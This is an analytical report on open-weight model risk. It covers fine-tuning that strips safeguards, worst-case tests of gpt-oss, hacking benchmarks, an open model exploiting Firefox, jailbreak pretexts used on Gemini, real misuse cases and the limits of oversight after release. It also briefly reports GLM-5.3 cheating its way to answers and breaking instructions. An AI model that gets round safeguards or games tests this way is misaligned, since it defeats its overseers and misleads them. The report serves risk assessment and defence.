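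Both calculations assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which could be the more expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. Data on how to make an actual weapon would probably be harder to assemble than a collection of scientific papers. Nobody has measured how good the data must be, so this obstacle is plausible but unproven. It may also be shrinking. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites evidence that the outputs of well-protected models can be used as training data to bring out harmful abilities in other models.

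Data is less of an obstacle for specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied ESM-2, a design for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically release such models with open weights, and some already leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

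Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced this improvement to 36% of its usual size on viral proteins and to 99% on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could get them easily.

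The model with 3 billion weights was 20 times the size of the one with 150 million, but restoring it took at least 30 times as much compute. If this trend continued, removing the safeguard from a very large model could take a lot of compute. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that larger language models needed fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their pre-training compute. It is too early to extrapolate either result to models with trillions of weights.

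### Stronger versions of filtering

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also tests a more precise filter, which removes only the words about the dangerous subject rather than whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in. In models with 1.8 billion weights, recovering from word-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens as recovering from RMU. Recovering from document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as RMU, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*.

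Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step on some of the removed medical documents with the sign of the usual weight update reversed:

w + c·η·∂L/∂w.

The suppression makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The constant c sets the strength of the suppression and was 5 in most of the experiments. Because the suppression runs throughout pre-training, the model never builds up medical knowledge without interference.

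The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Word-level filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

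Restoring the largest model took 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. But the fine-tuning still used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. By the same formula as before, that would take an H100 about half a minute. Even with suppression, restoring a model this small takes very little compute.

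These figures are far lower than those in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies define recovery differently. O'Brien's team used exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it learns many facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation. When they kept fine-tuning well past the point of recovery in the table, the model with suppression was still worse at medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but by then it was no worse than the one with word-level filtering.

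Even a much better filter wouldn't work against every danger. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as the details of particular viruses. O'Brien and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, since neither requires special knowledge. Hacking may be the hardest case. Casper and colleagues list removing skills that are closely tied to useful ones as an unsolved problem, and give offensive hacking and defensive computer security as their example. A developer can't easily remove everything that helps a model find flaws in software and still sell it as good at programming. Filtering therefore has the best experimental support of the safeguards but is least likely to help with hacking, the danger that has grown most visibly in 2026.

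### Costs without guarantees

A successful attack shows that removing a safeguard takes no more resources than the attacker used. If the attack fails, the safeguard may still be weak, because someone else might find a more efficient method.

Qi and colleagues compare a sensible claim about such safeguards to the security rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify the kinds of tampering, the data and the amount of computing. For example, it might be that no one had restored a certain ability with less than $1,000 of fine-tuning on public data. That could be useful to a developer worried about amateurs, even if it is little evidence that the model would withstand a government.

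Testers don't yet agree on how to produce such ratings. According to Casper and colleagues, no set of tests covers all the main ways of altering a model, and people can combine methods, for instance by merging a fine-tuned model with another. *TamperTest* improves the measurement by tracking a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could distinguish a safeguard that weakens slowly from one that fails in the first few steps.

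Safeguards in closed models are also imperfect, since people regularly find prompts that get around their refusals. But a closed lab can respond to the attempts it detects, whereas someone who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model doesn't need a new workaround for each question.

Some safeguards also work better in closed models. A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, which is a weakness if the model is downloadable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed lab could use this ability to give only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology, while everyone else used the same model without that information.

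Most developers of open-weight models have published little about their safeguards or how they tested them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done more than they reported. Only OpenAI had published tests of what its model, gpt-oss, could do after someone deliberately fine-tuned it for harm.

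## Tests of what open-weight models can do for an attacker

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They wanted to know how much it could help someone plan a biological attack or break into computers, as well as whether it would comply with harmful requests, which is what most tampering experiments measure.

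### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but can download gpt-oss and train it further. The researchers acted as this attacker, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

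They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general ability. For the biology version, they also trained it to answer questions using a web browser. The training data included public sets of biology questions, material made with specialists, and laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors for the model to find.

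The team then compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it measures | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that may require knowing people in the field | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
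| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using protocols that aren't online | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model beat human experts on the long answers but not at finding mistakes in protocols. This weakness matters because a novice in a laboratory needs help with experiments that go wrong as well as with facts. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web browsing.

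Training the model to hack achieved much less. After practice on 264 challenges, its score on professional-level challenges barely rose and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early on a promising approach. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so these results are a poor guide to newer models.

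A test that fails to bring out an ability also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and included no real undiscovered flaws, that they used simple tools, and that further pre-training might have added knowledge. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a downloaded program for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

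As a safeguard, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pre-training gpt-oss. In the study, the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the material seems to have had little effect, unlike the much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

### How other companies' releases affected the decision

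OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on whether someone could fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability under the company's risk policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach it.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. It found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This is an argument about marginal risk, so it depends on what others had published. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had kept their weights private, the same model would have been a much larger advance. The comparison changed during the study, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's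 tests.

OpenAI probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do, because it didn't fine-tune those models for harm or give them the same tools. Overestimating the risk is the more cautious error. But the release did add something, since even the unmodified gpt-oss scored clearly higher than the other models on TroubleshootingBench.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that small additions can accumulate. A fixed limit such as "High" guards against this, but only at companies that have one and test their models against it. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results more credible.

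### Biology tests since then

In July 2026, CAISI asked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

This test measured whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate. A long, confident answer about a pathogen could be wrong, so the results are better evidence of GLM-5.2's refusals than of its ability.

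CAISI's other results give some reason to worry. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, a much newer model than o3. OpenAI's reassuring results from 2025 therefore may not hold for the open-weight models of 2026. But a good exam score doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could guide a novice through laboratory work. The public evidence on biology is older and more limited than the evidence on hacking.

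### Chinese models on hacking tests

Late in 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but still worse than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Its tests of GLM-5.2 the following July also showed a wide gap:

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 48% |
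| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | 66% |

CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the code that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. The score is the share of milestones reached, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

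CAISI turned off the closed models' separate safety systems for these tests, so the scores compare what the models can do, not how much help a member of the public could get from them.

In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI later that month, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

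The two institutes also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

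At that success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. But on this network, the model starts with access, there is a route to the end built in on purpose, and no defenders respond to alarms. On a well-guarded network, defenders might shut the attacker out after the first failed attempt.

Attempts with open-weight models also cost less. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts, which partly compensates for a lower success rate.

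The models' refusals did little to hinder the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers asked again.

Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The company first gave access only to selected security partners and published the weights later in August. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

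Independent testers also found a large improvement in GLM-5.3, though it may not match those models. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model's ability to write exploits to be more than double its predecessor's. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks, but also break instructions in separate tests. Cheating can inflate a benchmark score, although a real attacker may not care how the model gets its answer.

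In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's ability and criticised its safeguards. Simple techniques that failed against Claude got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Stronger refusals would have protected the public mainly when people used GLM-5.3 through a service.

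### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software that people were using. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model compromised six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users.

Firefox is open source, and its developer, Mozilla, adds security fixes to the public code before the next version reaches users. Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines may reveal the flaw. Until users get the new version, even fully updated copies of Firefox remain vulnerable. Exploiting this interval, called the patch gap, used to take so much time and expertise that few attackers could do it.

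KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the researchers gave GLM-5.3 each version of the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public by the release date. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet, then let it work without further help for up to 48 hours. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

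GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker might not need all of that, but the $1,000 covers only repeating an attack after a working set-up has been developed.

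To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw from the patch gap with another that was not yet public, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch reported this second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, so the perfect record on those six versions may not extend to later ones.

The same approach failed against Chrome and cost about another $100,000. ExploitBench covers only one part of Chrome, and an exploit for one part may not get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are now public, as a possible stronger model.

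A closed model was able to do this kind of work first. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code isn't public. These success rates aren't comparable with Epoch's, because GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising flaws in each version. The order is consistent with Barry's finding that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in hacking by six to seven months.

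Now that a downloadable model can also do this task, no single company can withdraw the ability. Companies that host models could still do more to stop attackers, since none of the providers Epoch used, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise acted like real attackers. Better monitoring might catch some attackers who use hosted models, but not those who run private copies.

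The most dependable response is to shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but if a fix is public for seven days before release and an exploit takes two days to develop, attackers still have five days to use it, plus however long users take to install the update. Router software and phone operating systems are more exposed because their updates often take weeks or months.

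This experiment is closer to real harm than a benchmark score, but a criminal would still have to bring victims to the page, use what it stole and avoid getting caught. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Who can run the models

Running the largest models privately takes expensive hardware. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts GLM-5.3's base model at 700 billion weights. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 700 gigabytes, which would almost fill the memory of five Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model takes additional memory. Kimi K3, at 4 bits per weight, would need about ten of these chips.

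But people can also rent the chips. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, eight chips for 48 hours would cost $1,152, though H200s may cost more. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. That seems reasonable for fine-tuning, but cost is a much weaker barrier to running a model that already complies. Epoch didn't need its own hardware because it paid hosting companies for each use.

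If an attacker rents a machine, the hosting company might notice what is going on. Someone who wants complete privacy has to own the machine, which for now means using a smaller model. jyn's *a year to fix security* cites a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-flash ran at about 20 tokens a second on a graphics card costing around $6,000. At that speed, generating 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's network tests, would take 58 days. A real run would be faster because the model reads many of those tokens rather than writing them, but it would still be slow for an attack that has to finish before the next weekly update.

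Epoch AI's Firefox results are for the full GLM-5.3, so they don't show that the smaller version could do the same. But Epoch AI also found that models on consumer graphics cards lag by up to a year. If the same lag applies to hacking ability, a home computer could run a model as capable as GLM-5.3 some time in 2027.

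## Misuse recorded in the real world

Epoch's Firefox experiment measured what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. The best evidence of what people have done with such models concerns sexual images, because researchers can count the altered image models that people share and analysts can examine the pictures. Evidence about hacking is weaker because it comes largely from closed labs, which can monitor their own customers but not people who run downloaded models.

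### Image models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted image models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. It found 34,439 with the tag "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four in five were LoRAs for published models such as Stable Diffusion. Some creators needed only 20 photographs of the person, and a tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a consumer machine.

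Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models had Instagram-related tags, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, while one had shared 975. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

Nobody knows how many of these models people used for sexual images. About 15% had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Some descriptions openly mentioned sexual use, including one that said the creator had trained the model on explicit pictures.

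The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, on Civitai and Hugging Face:

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants meant to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Those variants' share of downloads on Civitai | 8.5% | 21% |

About 96% of the variants that depicted a real person depicted a woman, and none of the descriptions suggested that the person had consented. Nearly all of these variants were on Civitai.

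Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer image model, in August 2024. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month, and by December 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. Stable Diffusion had been available for about two years, so people could already make such pictures, but a better model that they could easily adapt seems to have increased the misuse. This is useful evidence about marginal risk, although the timing alone can't prove that Flux was the cause.

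People faked nude photographs with Photoshop long before they used LoRAs, so the harm itself didn't require open weights, but producing it this way did. Training a LoRA requires the model's weights or a company willing to do the training, and closed image services usually filter out such pictures.

### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts put 65% of the AI-made videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

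Between January and June 2026 the charity's analysts found 6,310 AI-made images of abuse. The total for the whole of 2025 had been 4,512, so half a year was enough to exceed it by 40% (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The latest figures cover only still images (InternetUA, 2026, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*).

The trend in still images has been less steady than this suggests. The 2025 total of images and videos was 14% higher than the year before, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of stills fell in 2025 before it rose again. The counts depend partly on where analysts look, and analysts can't see material on private devices or encrypted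 networks. AI-made material is still a small part of the abuse material they find.

The charity bases its evidence about tools on monitoring offenders' conversations. It calls open-source models "the tool of choice" because they run offline and nobody moderates their output. On dark-web forums, users advise each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, which they fear could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, including some that imitated known victims of abuse.

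Offenders had similar preferences in 2023. TechInformed reported that the charity found "overwhelming" agreement among them on one open-source image generator. Some complained that a newer version made explicit pictures harder to produce. Safeguards in later releases can therefore have some effect, but anyone who kept an older version can still use it.

These forums attract people who care a lot about anonymity, so their users may not represent everyone who makes such images. Other people use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude and require no technical skill. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of such apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped make or circulate the pictures. Users of these apps don't need to download a model and may not know whether the app runs an open-weight one.

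British children can report sexual images of themselves to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts the reports in which the child suspected the imagery was fake and analysts confirmed it was illegal. There were 268 in the first half of 2026 and 221 in all of 2025. These reports show who is being harmed, but a child usually can't know which tool somebody used to make the imagery.

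Offenders needed open weights to make the custom models on the dark web, because they had to retrain a model on material that no company could lawfully accept. When someone made a single fake with an app, open weights may have helped the app's developer, but the public evidence isn't good enough to say how often.

### Why the evidence from images came first

Image models gave the clearest early evidence, partly because good ones were available to download sooner. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open-source diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 as a marked change that allowed people without technical expertise to make abusive pictures. (A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in stages.) The weights of LLaMA, a language model, didn't leak until March 2023. Later in 2023, the Internet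 Watch Foundation reported finding over 20,000 suspected AI-made images on one dark-web forum in a month, though it classified only a minority as illegal under British law.

Images are also easier to trace than most other harmful outputs. The picture is itself the harm, and it has to circulate to reach other people, so analysts can find it. The file sometimes contains the names of the model, software and LoRAs that produced it, though people can remove them. A phishing email doesn't contain this information, and it looks much the same whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model wrote it.

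### Language models without refusals

According to Casper and colleagues, people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have identified other variants trained for malicious tasks. Removing refusals is cheap, but with this many altered models available, most people who want one don't need to make their own.

A count of altered models measures how many are available, not how often people misuse them. Novelists, security professionals, researchers who study safeguards and people who find refusals annoying all have reasons to want such a model. The count also depends on how copies are counted. Volunteers convert popular models into several formats, so a single altered model can appear many times on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues excluded replicas and quantized versions of base models from their hand-labelled sample,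 but a simple search for models advertised as "uncensored" would include them.

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add many downloads without adding a user. Someone can also download a model once and share it with a hundred friends, or use it to run a service for thousands of people. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b therefore don't mean that 3 million people use it. Hawkins and colleagues also couldn't simply add downloads from Hugging Face and Civitai, because they had monthly figures for the first and lifetime figures for the second.

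Even if researchers knew exactly how many people used a model, they would not know what those people did with it. The "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each, but one download might have led to no pictures or to thousands. To learn more, researchers would need surveys, logs from companies that host models, or evidence from seized computers.

An altered open-weight model is convenient for people who want harmful text because it doesn't refuse and nobody else sees the conversation. But there is little public evidence that much of the harm so far required such a model, since people also find prompts that get closed models to help.

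### Malware that calls a model

The best-documented attack with an open-weight language model took place in Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Russian government-backed hacking group APT28 was using a new program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL and Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, calls LAMEHUG. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

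PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. While the victim typed in requests for pictures, the program sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. It requested one-line Windows commands that would gather information about the computer and copy documents into a folder. The program ran whatever commands came back, then sent the results to a server the attackers controlled.

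APT28's PROMPTSTEAL called Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen access tokens, so the requests passed through a company that could in principle have logged or blocked them. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up only about 16 gigabytes, so a state-backed group could easily have run it on its own server.

Open weights were incidental to this attack, or at most convenient. The requests were for simple commands that APT28's programmers could have written into the malware themselves. A closed model could have supplied them too, particularly since neither prompt mentioned stealing anything. Google described other malware from 2025 that used closed models or whatever the victim had installed:

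| Program | What it asks a model to do | Which model | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Write commands that collect files and system information | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight), through Hugging Face | In use |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrite the malware's own code so that antivirus software misses it | Google's Gemini (closed) | Experimental |
| QUIETVAULT | Search the victim's computer for passwords and other secrets | AI tools already on that computer | In use |

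PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, but could not have shut down a copy of Qwen running on a Russian server.

Criminals also sell hacking tools that they advertise as custom-built AI. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a dark-web toolkit sold this way that relied on public models such as Gemini, along with open-source agent software. Criminals were stealing API keys to pay for this kind of use. A seller's description is therefore poor evidence of which model a tool uses, including whether it is an altered open-weight model.

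More recent attacks are more serious, but it is hard to tell whether the attackers used open or closed models. In May 2026 Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. A finished exploit may not show which model helped write it.

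The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) as of November described attackers moving from simple prompts to multi-agent frameworks, programs in which several AI agents divide the work. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting these frameworks to carry out multi-stage break-ins faster. The frameworks can often switch between models, so attackers who use an open-source framework aren't necessarily using an open-weight model.

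The known cases may also be a poor guide to future misuse. PROMPTSTEAL used a model that could write short commands, but GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox by itself in Epoch's test. An attacker who wanted that ability without a company monitoring its use would have good reason to download the model.

### What closed providers can see

Far more of the published cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models than open ones. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because it had enough detail about what each user was doing. It found that the users had sought help with all 14 broad categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, from scouting a target to doing the final damage.

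Google has similar evidence about Gemini. One hacking group with links to China asked how to exploit a computer it had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then said it was taking part in a hacking competition and got useful answers. An Iranian state-backed group posed as students. The refusals didn't stop these groups for long, but Google could still see what they were doing and disable their accounts.

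The Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the group's operations. If the group had given the same script to a downloaded model on its own machine, no outsider would have seen the conversation.

This creates a large bias in the published cases. If n people misuse a type of model, and investigators detect and publish a fraction d of those cases, the number on record is

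n × d.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse closed models and 1,000 misuse downloaded open-weight models. If investigators publish 20% of the closed-model cases and 1% of the open-weight ones, the record will contain 200 closed-model cases and 10 open-weight ones, even though both kinds of misuse are equally common. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so the high number of closed-model cases can't show which kind of model criminals prefer.

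Investigators can still learn about private use after an attack. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant division and on activity in Gemini. Malware that contains its model's name, as PROMPTSTEAL did, leaves good evidence on the victim's computer, but an attacker who uses a model only to plan the break-in or write the code may leave none.

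Hosted open-weight models fall in between. The hosting company can choose to monitor its customers, but none of the hosts in Epoch's experiment intervened.

For sexual imagery, the bias is partly reversed. Open-weight image models produce files that people share under the names of their targets, and anybody can count them. When a closed service blocks a request for a fake nude, the public usually has nothing to find. Hawkins and colleagues' count of 34,439 models has no equivalent for closed services, so it can't show what share of all fake images comes from open weights.

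The sources also use different units. Anthropic counts accounts, the Internet Watch Foundation counts images, Civitai counts downloads, and Google describes malware and hacking groups. One person can open ten accounts and one program can infect thousands of computers, so the reports can't be compared directly. Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

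### Mass-casualty attacks

There appears to be no publicly known case of an open-weight model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The public evidence about biological and chemical weapons consists mainly of tests and warnings. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

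The absence of a known case is only weak evidence of safety. Such attacks are rare with or without AI, police may keep a failed plot secret, and a plotter who used a downloaded model would leave no record with its developer. There has also been little time for misuse of recent models to come to light. GLM-5.2 has been available only since June 2026, and somebody using it to help make a biological weapon would probably need months of laboratory work.

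## Oversight after release and the rules that apply

A company that runs a closed model can see every request, because the requests pass through its computers. Most methods of overseeing a model after launch depend on this access. They don't work once someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves, although some still work when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company.

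### Which tools still work

| Tool | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer can see requests | The host can see them, if it looks | Nobody else sees them |
| Account bans | Work until the user opens another account | Work until the user finds another host | There are no accounts |
| Patches | Reach every user at once | Reach the host's customers if it installs them | Reach only users who choose to install them |
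| Withdrawal | Ends all access | Ends access through that host | Doesn't affect saved copies |
| Tracing misuse | Logs link requests to an account | Logs do the same, if the host keeps them | Investigators rely on clues in files or malware |
| Watermarks on output | The developer can add them | The host can add them | The user can leave them out |

Patches to an open-weight model can fail even without malicious users. Bengio and colleagues point out that products built on the model inherit its flaws, and that the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. Withdrawal works far better for closed models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that two versions of Anthropic's Mythos went out of service in 2026.

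Researchers can sometimes trace an altered copy to the published model it descends from, or find a hidden mark that the developer put in the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes both methods and notes that people can defeat them with some effort. Even a successful trace identifies only the model, so investigators still have to find the person who used it.

Watermarks on text depend on who runs the software. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the program that picks the words slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many of a passage's n words come from the favoured half. Ordinary text would contain about n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 200 words that means 100, give or take 7. If the count is 140, the excess is

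(140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations,

which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million passages.

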